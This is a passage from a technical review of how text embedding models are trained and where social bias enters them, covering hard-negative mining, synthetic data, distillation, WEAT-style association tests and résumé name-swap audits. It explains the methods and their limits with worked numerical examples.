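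Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba instead keep the causal mask, add an end marker to the text and use the marker's hidden state as the embedding. This design has done at least as well on benchmarks as removing the mask, so removing it can't be essential.

The pooling method might influence how much a name affects the score. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a small model meant to react to changes in facts but not in style. Its developers chose last-token pooling because averaging might dilute a small factual change. Averaging might also dilute a name. A two-token name in a 500-token résumé directly contributes 0.4% of the average, though attention also carries information about the name into the other tokens' states.

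Most current models also take an instruction describing the task. *One Embedder, Any Task* (2022) introduced INSTRUCTOR, which gives the same text different embeddings for different tasks. It was trained on 330 datasets with human-written instructions. In Qwen3 Embedding, the instruction comes before the query, so the query's tokens can draw on it despite the causal mask. Documents get no instruction, so one index can serve searches with different instructions.

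NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Embed needs a short prefix on both queries and documents. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) explains that this is because the model averages over all tokens, including those in the prefix.

Instructions make bias harder to study, because changing the instruction can change a résumé's score for the same job advert. Strictly speaking, a result for a model therefore applies only to the instruction the researchers used.

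### From weakly matched pairs to labelled data

Contrastive training usually has two stages. Developers first train the model on a very large set of unchecked text pairs, called weakly supervised data, and then on a smaller set of better pairs. Microsoft's 2022 E5 models are an early example. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba note that the weakly supervised pairs for E5 and similar models came mainly from sources such as question-and-answer forums and academic papers.

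For Qwen3 Embedding, a language model wrote the pairs. The developers took documents from Qwen3's own pretraining corpus and had Qwen3-32B, a generative model with 32 billion parameters, write a query for each in two steps:

1. A retrieval model picks the five most relevant characters for the document from a library of personas. Qwen3-32B chooses the one most likely to be interested in it, as well as a type of question and a level of difficulty.
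2. Qwen3-32B writes a query from that character's point of view, with a given length and language.

Together with similar methods for other tasks, this method produced about 150 million pairs. It lets developers control the languages and difficulty of the pairs, which is especially useful for languages with little data. It can also introduce bias. For example, if Qwen3-32B tends to select male characters for engineering documents, the queries may reflect that.

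In the second stage, the developers trained the models on about 7 million labelled pairs from public datasets such as MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with relevant passages, and on 12 million of the synthetic pairs. They kept only synthetic pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This filter could add bias, because an embedding model that gives queries in a dialect scores that are too low would remove good pairs in that dialect.

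Finally, the developers merged several versions of the model saved during the second stage. They used spherical interpolation, which combines two sets of parameters along an arc instead of a straight line. Other teams use a weighted average. Moreira and colleagues averaged four to eight separately trained models and gained 0.8% to 1.5% over the best single one.

Zhang and colleagues tested what the steps contribute to the smallest model. The table shows average scores out of 100 on two versions of MTEB.

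| Version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Multilingual | English |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 58.49 | 60.63 |
| Without synthetic data | 61.21 | 65.59 |
| Without merging | 62.56 | 68.18 |
| Complete recipe | 64.33 | 70.70 |

A larger backbone may need less training on weakly supervised pairs. E5-mistral-7b-instruct, a successor to E5 built on a Mistral model, skipped that stage. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024), a review of the best models at the time, explains that the backbone had already been trained on enough web text. According to *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, its developers generated 500,000 synthetic examples in 93 languages, with 150,000 different instructions. Trained on these alone, the model averaged 63.1 on MTEB, against 66.6 with labelled data added. The labelled data raised the retrieval score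 from 46.9 to 56.9 but left clustering almost unchanged, at 50.3 compared with 50.5.

### How much of the result comes from pretraining

*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much pretraining contributes. The researchers pretrained generative backbones with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch, on about 10 and 20 billion tokens of Japanese or English, and compared them with existing backbones of the same size and design pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. They gave all the backbones the same contrastive training. The extensively pretrained backbones produced better embedding models in all four comparisons, by 4.4 to 5.7 points on average.

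Okada and colleagues also pretrained BERT-style models from scratch. These models learn to fill in missing words and can use the context on both sides of a word. With equal pretraining, they beat the generative models in every comparison, so the design of the generative models does not explain their success. The amount of pretraining does not fully explain it either, because a backbone trained on 100 billion tokens did about as well as another trained on 18 trillion. The extensively pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter Japanese model scored 55.47 points on retrieval, below the BERT-style model's 61.11.

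These experiments strengthen the case for inheritance by showing that contrastive training preserves much of what a backbone learned, at least where it helps with the benchmark tasks. Okada and colleagues did not test whether stereotypes also survive. Contrastive training can be very short. Moreira and colleagues trained their largest model on 500,000 examples in three hours and 40 minutes on eight processors.

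### Mining hard negatives

Labelled datasets usually specify which document answers a query but not which wrong answers would be most useful for training. Developers therefore mine these wrong answers, called negatives, by running each query through an existing search system and using some of the highest-ranked documents, leaving out the known positive.

The highest-ranking documents are often correct answers that nobody has labelled, so mining produces false negatives, as in-batch sampling does. The problem grows as search systems improve, because a better system ranks more of the unlabelled answers near the top.

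A common remedy is to drop every candidate that scores more than about 95% of the positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so a candidate at 0.78 is dropped as a probable match and one at 0.75 stays as a hard negative. Moreira and colleagues took this rule from an earlier NVIDIA model, NV-Retriever. *Saidzoda-Tajik-E5-Large* (2026), which describes a search model for Tajik, combines the rule with two other precautions. The developers picked one negative at random from ranks 10 to 50 and required it to come from a different law, document or article than the positive. They found a suitable negative for 71% of the pairs in their specialist domains.

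The rule's effect depends on how the mining model distributes its scores. If the model gave even unrelated texts a cosine of 0.9, a positive at 0.94 would set the limit for negatives at 0.893, and no document would qualify.

Qwen3 Embedding applies a more lenient rule during training, using the model's current scores. It excludes a negative from the loss only if its similarity to the query exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1. If the positive scores 0.70, a document scoring 0.82 is excluded, but one scoring 0.78 still counts as a negative.

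Neither rule catches a false negative that the mining model scores too low. Suppose an advert's positive is a résumé with a score of 0.80, and two other applicants, Michael and Emily, are just as suitable. The mining model gives Michael 0.77 and Emily 0.75 because of their names. With a limit of 0.76, the rule removes Michael's résumé from the negatives but keeps Emily's, so training pushes hers away from the advert. If this happens often, a small bias in the mining model produces wrong labels for the new model, which may learn a larger bias from them.

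### When synthetic negatives hurt

Developers can ask a language model to write hard negatives instead of searching for them. This could supply near misses that a collection lacks, such as a passage about the right event but the wrong year. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University and Huawei, tested the idea using nDCG@10, a score for the ten top-ranked documents on which 100 is a perfect ranking.

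| Negatives used in training | mMARCO-zh (Chinese) | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined only | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Synthetic only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both, simply mixed | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with the researchers' corrections | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Training on synthetic negatives alone failed almost completely, and adding them to mined negatives reduced the score on three of the four datasets. To find the cause, the researchers examined 2,000 Chinese queries, each with 15 mined and three synthetic negatives. When they grouped the embeddings of all the texts, about 24% of the synthetic negatives fell into groups that contained only synthetic negatives. Many of these were vague or off topic.

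The model learned to recognize the style of machine-written text, so better-written synthetic negatives would not have solved the problem. A document in that style was always a wrong answer during training, so the model could reject it by style alone, whether or not it answered the query. Late in training, the average probability the model gave a synthetic negative had fallen from 0.058 to about 0.00004. These negatives still changed the parameters, increasingly in directions that had little to do with relevance.

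One correction to synthetic negatives has a language model first list what the positive must contain to answer the query, then write a negative that violates one of those requirements. Another adds a term to the loss that makes synthetic negatives harder to distinguish from mined ones by their scores alone.

*Focus On Facts* reports a simpler version of the same problem. Texts from scientific papers contained stray line breaks left over from PDF files, and the language model often removed them when it wrote positives and negatives. The developers cleaned up all the texts to prevent the embedding model from using line breaks as a shortcut.

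Synthetic negatives can create a bias against machine-written text, even if the backbone had none, because the embedding model can learn to reject documents that a language model wrote. In Qwen3 Embedding's synthetic retrieval pairs, the language model writes the queries and the documents come from the corpus, so the embedding model can't use this shortcut to tell documents apart.

### Learning from a teacher model

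Developers often train small models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. For example, jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, a 677-million-parameter model from February 2026, uses the smallest Qwen3 model as its backbone and Qwen3-Embedding-4B as its teacher (Jina AI, *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small*, 2026). The student first learns from the teacher's embeddings, then receives contrastive training for specific tasks (Jina AI, *jina embeddings v5 text small*). Akram, Sturua and colleagues (2026) report in *jina-embeddings-v5-text* that this combination works better for small models than either method alone.

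A student can also learn from the teacher's similarity scores, which works even if the two models' vectors have different lengths. Kolodin and colleagues used this method for their smallest model, with 480 million parameters. For each query, they convert the teacher's cosines with eight candidate documents into probabilities, by dividing them by 0.05 and applying the same formula as in InfoNCE. They do the same for the student. The loss is

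L = 0.3 · Σⱼ Tⱼ log(Tⱼ/Sⱼ) + 0.7 · InfoNCE

where Tⱼ and Sⱼ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for document j. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

This part of the loss would also transfer a teacher's bias. Suppose the teacher scores two résumés that are identical except for the name, giving Michael's 0.81 and Emily's 0.79. Dividing the gap of 0.02 by 0.05 gives 0.4, and exp(0.4) is 1.49, so the teacher's probability for Michael's résumé is 1.49 times its probability for Emily's. The divergence is smallest when the student's scores have the same gap.

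In this case, distillation raised the model's scores only slightly, by 0.09 points in English, 0.12 in Russian and 0.22 for computer code. Kolodin and colleagues evaluated each model only once.

Nemotron 3.5 Embed, which NVIDIA released in December 2026, combines several of these methods. It builds on Nemotron 3 Embed, a text model whose 8-billion-parameter version has a Mistral backbone (NVIDIA, 2026). The smaller version started from a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model, which the developers pruned to 1.14 billion parameters (NVIDIA, 2026). Pruning removes parts of a network that contribute little. Oldridge reports that the developers considered retrieval quality when pruning and that distillation helped the compact models retain most of that quality.

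### Training for clustering

In clustering, both texts in a pair play the same role, unlike the short query and long document in retrieval. The goal is to put texts of the same kind close together. Developers can make training pairs from any labeled collection, such as news articles sorted by topic. Two articles with the same label form a positive pair, and an article with a different label serves as a negative.

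In-batch negatives work badly with such pairs. If a collection has 20 equally common topics, each text in a batch of 1,024 shares its topic with about 51 others, all of which would be false negatives. Kolodin and colleagues avoid this by turning off in-batch negatives after the first stage of training. In the later stages, each query has one positive and seven selected negatives.

Labels can also make social features useful to the model. Suppose biographies are labeled with one of two equally common occupations, one with 80% men and the other with 80% women. Two people in the same occupation then have the same gender 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% for two people picked at random. Placing people of the same gender closer together therefore lowers the loss, unless the model can tell the occupations apart perfectly from the rest of the text.

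Clustering can conflict with retrieval. A good clustering model gives two papers on image recognition nearly the same vector, but a search for the method used in one of them has to rank that paper above the other. For vectors of length 1, a query's cosine similarities to two documents can't differ by more than the distance between the documents' vectors. If the two papers have a cosine similarity of 0.999, this distance is 0.045, and the query's similarities to them will usually differ by less.

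An instruction that specifies which kind of similarity the user wants can reduce the conflict between retrieval and clustering. Jina AI goes further and trains a separate adapter for each task. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how the backbone model processes a text. Retrieval uses separate prompts for queries and documents, whereas clustering treats all texts alike, and each task has its own contrastive loss. A company that wants to search and group its documents therefore needs two vectors for each document, and the results of a bias test on one set of vectors may not apply to the other.

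### What MTEB and its successors measure

MTEB scores each kind of task with its own measure. For retrieval this is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. It starts from

DCG@10 = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where i is the rank, from 1 to 10, and relᵢ is the relevance of the document at that rank, often just 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. A relevant document counts 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.29 at rank 10. Dividing the sum by the highest DCG that any ranking could reach gives nDCG. If a query has two relevant documents and the model puts them at ranks 1 and 3, the score is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.92. Benchmarks usually multiply it by 100.

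For clustering, the benchmark groups the embeddings with k-means and compares the groups with human labels. The score is the V-measure, which combines two quantities:

homogeneity = 1 − H(label | group) / H(label)

completeness = 1 − H(group | label) / H(group)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(label | group) is the uncertainty about a text's label once we know its group. Homogeneity (h) is 1 if every group contains only one label, and completeness (c) is 1 if all texts with the same label are in the same group. The V-measure is their harmonic mean, 2hc / (h + c).

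Other tasks test, for example, whether cosine similarities agree with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, or whether a simple classifier can sort texts by their embeddings. The multilingual successor, MMTEB, has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. RTEB, a newer benchmark, covers only retrieval, and some of its datasets are private so that developers can't train on them.

Different models lead on different tests. In June 2025, Qwen3-Embedding-8B led the multilingual leaderboard with a score of 70.58, ahead of Google's Gemini Embedding with 68.37. By October 21, 2025, an NVIDIA model had taken the lead, according to *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025). Kolodin and colleagues compared their models with leaderboard scores from August 8, 2026, but left out that NVIDIA model. Among the models they compared, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored highest in English (75.23) and on the multilingual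 test, their own largest model scored highest in Russian (74.98), and F2LLM-v2-14B scored highest on code (80.75). On RTEB, the Nemotron 3.5 family had the best results as of November 30, 2026.

None of these scores measures social bias. The multilingual leaderboard covers nine types of task, but none tests whether changing a name or a dialect changes the similarity. The closest measure it offers is the gap in a model's performance between languages, which the overall average hides.

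nDCG can miss a bias completely. If the two relevant documents at ranks 1 and 3 are the résumés of a man and an equally qualified woman, swapping them leaves the score at 0.92. A model that always put the man first would score exactly as well as one that put each of them first half the time.

Bias can lower a model's V-measure, but the score doesn't show that bias is the cause. Suppose a model has to group four accountants (three men and one woman) and four nurses (three women and one man) by occupation. If it separates them only by gender, its V-measure is 0.19 rather than 0, because gender gives some information about occupation in this sample. A model that confused the two occupations for reasons unrelated to gender could get the same low score.

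### Where bias can enter

The table lists six places where a bias can enter an embedding model. Mined negatives, synthetic texts and a teacher's scores can all carry biases from another model's pretraining corpus. Such a bias counts as acquired, but it may originally come from the same kind of web text that the backbone was pretrained on.

Qwen3's pretraining data can influence jina-embeddings-v5-text-small through its own backbone, its teacher's backbone and the synthetic pairs used to train the teacher, which Qwen3-32B wrote. The Qwen3 models involved may all have been pretrained on the same corpus. Finding the same bias in Qwen3 and in an embedding model built from it therefore doesn't prove that the bias survived contrastive training, because the pairs written by Qwen3-32B could have reintroduced it.

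| Entry point | How a bias can get in | Type | Habits of a pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone weights | Contrastive training leaves an association from pretraining in place | Inherited | Direct |
| Web pairs | Paired texts share a dialect or outlook because they come from the same community | Acquired | None through another model, though the corpus may contain the same pages |
| Human relevance labels | Annotators or users prefer certain kinds of text | Acquired | None |
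| Mined negatives | The mining model underrates a suitable text, which then becomes a negative | Acquired | **Indirect**, if the mining model is itself built on a pretrained model |
| Synthetic texts | The language model writes stereotypes into the pairs or leaves traces of its style | Acquired | **Indirect**, through the model that writes them |
| A teacher's scores | The student copies differences between groups | Acquired | **Indirect**, through the teacher's backbone |

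## Association tests on the vectors

The oldest evidence of bias in embeddings comes from association tests, which examine the vectors without running a search or other task. Researchers check whether the vectors for words associated with one group, such as women's names, lie closer to the vectors for certain attributes than another group's do.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues started this line of work in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and ranked occupations along the resulting direction. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, captain and architect near the male end. A program then produced 150 word pairs that differed in roughly the same way as "she" and "he". Ten American crowdworkers rated each pair. For 29 of the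 pairs, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", at least half of the raters judged the pair to be a stereotype.

The ranking of occupations was similar in GloVe vectors trained on web pages (a correlation of 0.81), so it was not limited to one corpus. Counting phrases would have been misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what readers don't expect. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to the female words because it depends on all the contexts in which "nurse" appears.

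### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published the standard test, known as WEAT, in 2017. It uses two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = average cos(**w**, **a**) over A − average cos(**w**, **b**) over B

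and the effect size is

d = [ average s(x) over X − average s(y) over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In this example with invented cosines, the targets are men's and women's names, and the attributes are career words and family words.

| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
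| Amy | 0.22 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| Lisa | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.04 |

The average of s is 0.09 for the men's names and −0.05 for the women's, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.085, so d is 1.65.

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. It divides the same names into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original difference. With two names in each list, there are only six divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6; with eight in each list, there are 12,870.

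The effect size, d, measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and it can't exceed 2. If every s in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.65. A large d therefore doesn't imply a large gap in cosine similarity.

Caliskan and colleagues modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people pair a concept with one attribute than with another. They ran WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and found every human association they looked for. The table shows six of their comparisons.

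| Targets | Attributes | d for people | d for word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's names, women's names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male words, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male words, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
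| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because the human figures describe variation between people and the embedding figures describe variation between words.

Some of the associations match real statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's vector and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States in 2015. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) also reports a correlation with British employment statistics. An accurate association can still bias a score, since the share of engineers who are men doesn't help an employer find an engineer.

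### Tracing a bias to particular documents

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, identified the documents responsible for a WEAT score. They defined a document's contribution as the effect size with the full corpus minus the effect size after retraining without that document.

Retraining once for every document would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated the effect of removing each one. GloVe learns from a table of how often words occur near each other, and each document adds its own counts to that table. The researchers subtracted one document's counts and used an influence function, which estimates how a small change in the training data would change the trained parameters. They held everything constant except the vectors of the words in the test, so they could calculate the change for each word separately.

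They then checked the estimates by removing whole sets of documents and retraining. The predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985). In 20 years of *New York Times* articles, the association of science and arts words with male and female words had an effect size of 1.14. Removing the thousand articles that contributed most to it, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association. Removing the top 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the corpus, also reduced the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing randomly chosen documents significantly changed the effect size for only two of 36 sets.

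Most of the influential articles affected the bias in ways that made sense. Obituaries of male scientists increased it, as did a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so a search for articles that mention "physics" near "he" would have missed them.

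Brunet and colleagues found that rare words in the test, such as "hers" and "astronomy", were especially sensitive to the removal of documents. A few articles can shift those words' vectors considerably, which shifts the whole score because the word lists are so short. The results therefore don't mean that 0.07% of the articles caused all the gender bias in the vectors.

This is the most direct evidence linking a corpus to biased vectors, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a large embedding model. The experiment requires the training corpus, which companies such as Mistral keep private. Checking the estimates also requires retraining the model many times, which is practical for GloVe but not for a model with billions of parameters. In addition, a transformer has no table of counts from which to subtract a document.

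The mathematics is now less of an obstacle. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extended the method to deep networks, including for bias tests unrelated to the training task, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to large language models. For an embedding model, the calculation would have to follow a document through both pretraining and contrastive training. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) mentions a tool for handling training in several stages. Researchers could use OpenEmbed's public training pairs to trace bias acquired from those pairs, but not bias from the corpus used to pretrain its backbone.

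### From words to sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted WEAT to models that embed whole sentences. Its version, SEAT, puts each word into simple sentences such as "This is Katie." and "There is love." and applies the same formula to the sentence vectors. The table shows the effect sizes for four of the seven models tested.

| Sentence test | Averaged GloVe vectors | Universal Sentence Encoder | GPT (2018) | BERT |
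|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.56 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 1.74 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

BERT looks almost free of bias here, but its effect size for flowers and insects is also much lower than GloVe's. The web text used to train these models is very unlikely to have become more favorable to insects, so the test is probably less sensitive on BERT. The results were also inconsistent, since BERT associated mathematics and arts with gender very clearly (p = 0.00001) but showed no significant association for science and arts (p = 0.14). May and colleagues conclude that the test can reveal bias but can't show that a model has none, and they suspect that cosine similarity is a poor measure for such models.

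*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) tested this suspicion. In GPT-2, hidden states share a component so large that the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.997. If this component raised every cosine equally, the increase would cancel out in s, but it can affect some words more than others. The paper subtracted the average vector and rescaled the space so that the vectors varied equally in every direction. Across seven models and ten WEAT tests, more than 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance, and effect sizes moved both up and down.

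### Tests on current embedding models

Contrastive training spreads vectors out, so association tests should work better on embedding models than on BERT or GPT-2. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models, including products from OpenAI, Cohere, Amazon and Voyage AI. It measured whether each model associated the names of several dozen occupations more strongly with "woman" or "man", and with "girl" or "boy".

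Most models associated "nurse" and "homemaker" with the female words, and "manager" and "captain" with the male ones. Results for other occupations often differed between models. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 placed "CEO" closer to the female words, and the Chinese-language version of a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did the same with "sheriff", though the test was in English. Results also depended on which gendered words were used. Cohere's model associated "lawyer" and "accountant" more with "man" than with "woman", but more with "girl" than with "boy".

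The differences ranged from about −0.02 to 0.02 for Voyage AI's model and from about −0.2 to 0.5 for msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, a search model trained on MS MARCO. Voyage AI's model may have smaller differences only because all its similarities fall in a narrower range, so it isn't necessarily fairer. Llama-2-70b, a generative model without contrastive training, associated every occupation, including construction worker, with the female words. A likely explanation is that "woman" lies closer than "man" to most words in that model, perhaps because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. WEAT would cancel such a constant difference by comparing two lists of targets, but Rakivnenko and colleagues looked at each occupation separately.

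Stereotyped associations are still detectable in current models. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) of the Japanese company Recruit applied WEAT to the language of job postings, using embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. With the gender word lists from Caliskan and colleagues, they found effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45, in the same range as many of the results for GloVe.

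Most of the word lists come from American psychology and don't transfer easily to other languages. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that an existing Spanish translation kept names such as Amy, which is uncommon and sounds upper-class in Spanish. Nearly all its nouns for science and for art were also grammatically feminine. This distorts the result because words of the same grammatical gender have similar vectors. The team replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have both forms, such as *científico* and *científica*. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) covers more European languages.

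In India, *BhashaKritika* (2025) used Hindi word lists on caste, religion, region, race and gender to check synthetic pretraining text before anyone trained a model on it. Santhosh, Govind and colleagues (2025), in *IndiCASA*, collected 2,575 sentences that express or contradict Indian stereotypes, such as a Dalit family living in a small hut or in a luxurious mansion. Existing models barely separated the two kinds, because the sentences share most of their words. The models could still be biased, because a small difference in similarity can change a ranking.

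### Do the scores predict bias in use?

The main objection to association tests is that a model's score may be a poor predictor of how a system built on it treats people. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this with hundreds of models. They strengthened or weakened the gender associations in word vectors, either by leaving out some of the training sentences or by moving the vectors after training. They then used each set of vectors in a system for detecting hate speech or for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to), and compared the vectors' WEAT score with the gaps in the system's accuracy between groups.

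"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" found no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications that held across tasks, languages and types of vector. For coreference, WEAT predicted bias moderately well with word2vec but not with fastText, a similar method that also uses parts of words. For hate speech, correlations were absent, limited to particular conditions or even negative. The paper advises developers to test applications directly.

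One reply is that the two measures captured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists taken from the application tests and found a moderate to high correlation for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a measure of bias in a model's vectors correlated with application bias only when researchers measured both on the same dataset. On another dataset, r² fell to 0.025. Both results support using association tests that closely match the application, but neither supports WEAT as a general measure. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

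The objection applies only partly to search. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiments, a second neural network learned from the vectors and could ignore or amplify an association. A dense retriever ranks documents directly by cosine similarity, with no second network to change an association's effect. But a résumé contains hundreds of words besides the name, so an association between two isolated words may have almost no effect on its score.

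### Inherited or acquired?

The bias in word vectors comes from the corpus, which is their only training data. Levy and Goldberg's formula for word2vec reflects this, and Brunet and colleagues changed the bias by changing the corpus. For a text embedding model, an association test measures the combined effect of pretraining and contrastive training. A match between the test results and employment statistics doesn't help to show which of the two produced the bias, because web pages and contrastive training pairs can both reflect the same labour market.

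Results from testing the backbone before and after contrastive training would be hard to interpret. Suppose the effect size d for names and careers rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The training pairs may have added a stereotype, or contrastive training may have spread out the vectors and made an inherited stereotype measurable. Running the flowers and insects test on both versions would help distinguish these explanations. If its effect size rose by a similar amount, better measurement would be the more likely cause.

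## Résumé audits that change only the name

A résumé audit changes only the name in a document and compares the scores, which shows how much the name matters in a document of a thousand words, something an association test can't do. Economists developed the method to study employers. In a field experiment in the early 2000s, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts with fictitious résumés and found that those with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Wilson and Caliskan applied the method to embedding models in 2024.

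### How the audit worked

The three models tested all descend from Mistral-7B. E5-mistral-7b-instruct and GritLM-7B are versions of it with different further training. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is E5-mistral-7b-instruct with another round of contrastive training, which included classification and clustering tasks.

The 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions came from public collections, and a US government tool sorted them into nine occupations, from chief executives to secondary school teachers. Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The 120 first names came from a database of names that people associate with a particular race and gender. There were 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, plus 40 more White names for a supplementary test.

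The researchers compared each job description with every résumé from the same occupation under each of the 80 main names. With 39,814 pairs of description and résumé, this gives about 3.2 million comparisons per model. For each comparison, they averaged the cosine similarities from ten versions they wrote of the instruction that precedes the job description.

For each description, they selected the 10% of named résumés with the highest similarity. In accounting, for example, 133 résumés with 80 names each make 10,640 candidates, of whom 1,064 pass. A chi-square test then checks whether the groups are equally represented among those selected. It computes

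χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is the number selected from a group and E is the number expected if names made no difference. With two groups, a value above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. One test for each model and occupation makes 27 tests per comparison.

### The results and a correction

The table shows how often each group had a significant advantage.

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
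|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Women's and men's names (corrected) | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men's and Black men's names | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women's and Black women's names | 48.1% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Black women's and Black men's names | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women's and White men's names | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

The original paper had the figures in the second row reversed, with men ahead in 51.9% of tests and women in 11.1%. The recruiting-software company Pin (2026) reports that Wilson and Caliskan published an erratum in August 2026 because a bug in their code had inverted every result for gender alone. The other results stand, and a team at Salzburg University replicated them. GeekWire's headline about a preference for "white and male" candidates and Wilson and Caliskan's 2025 summary both predate the correction.

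The corrected figures fit the rest of the table better, since women were ahead more often than men among both Black and White names. But they undermine the paper's conclusion that the models treat both White and male identities as the default. They also affect its conclusion that the preferences do not follow the make-up of each occupation. The three tests that originally favoured women, all with GritLM, were for engineers, sales workers, and marketing and sales managers. Once reversed, they favour men, and engineering has the smallest share of women of the nine occupations (15.4%). Three tests are too few to show that preferences follow an occupation's make-up, but these three are no longer evidence against it.

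The race figures have another problem. Most percentages in the table correspond to a whole number of tests out of 27, such as 51.9% for 14 tests and 11.1% for three. But one of the race figures, 8.6%, falls between two tests (7.4%) and three, and Wilson and Caliskan do not explain it, even in the appendix. The race figures do fit 81 tests, split 69, 7 and 5, allowing for rounding. Counting the 27 tests at three cut-offs would give that total, and the paper mentions that Black names led only with E5-mistral "at any threshold". If this guess is right, the study's best-known figure isn't purely a result for the top 10%.

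### How a gap of 0.01 affects who passes

The number of significant tests doesn't measure the size of the advantage, which depends on how large the shift in scores is relative to their spread. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for a job, half from each of two groups, and the employer looks at the 100 with the highest scores. Each group's cosine scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, but one group's names raise its average by 0.01.

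The gap is then half a standard deviation, so the two averages lie 0.25 standard deviations above and below the overall average. The cut-off, t, has to let through 10% of all applicants:

½ [1 − Φ(t − 0.25)] + ½ [1 − Φ(t + 0.25)] = 0.10

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The solution is t = 1.32. The favoured group's pass rate is 1 − Φ(1.07), or 14.2%, and the other group's is 1 − Φ(1.57), or 5.8%. The table repeats the calculation for two other spreads.

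| Standard deviation of scores | Pass rate, favoured group | Pass rate, other group | Places out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12.2% | 7.8% | 61 and 39 |
| 0.02 | 14.2% | 5.8% | 71 and 29 |
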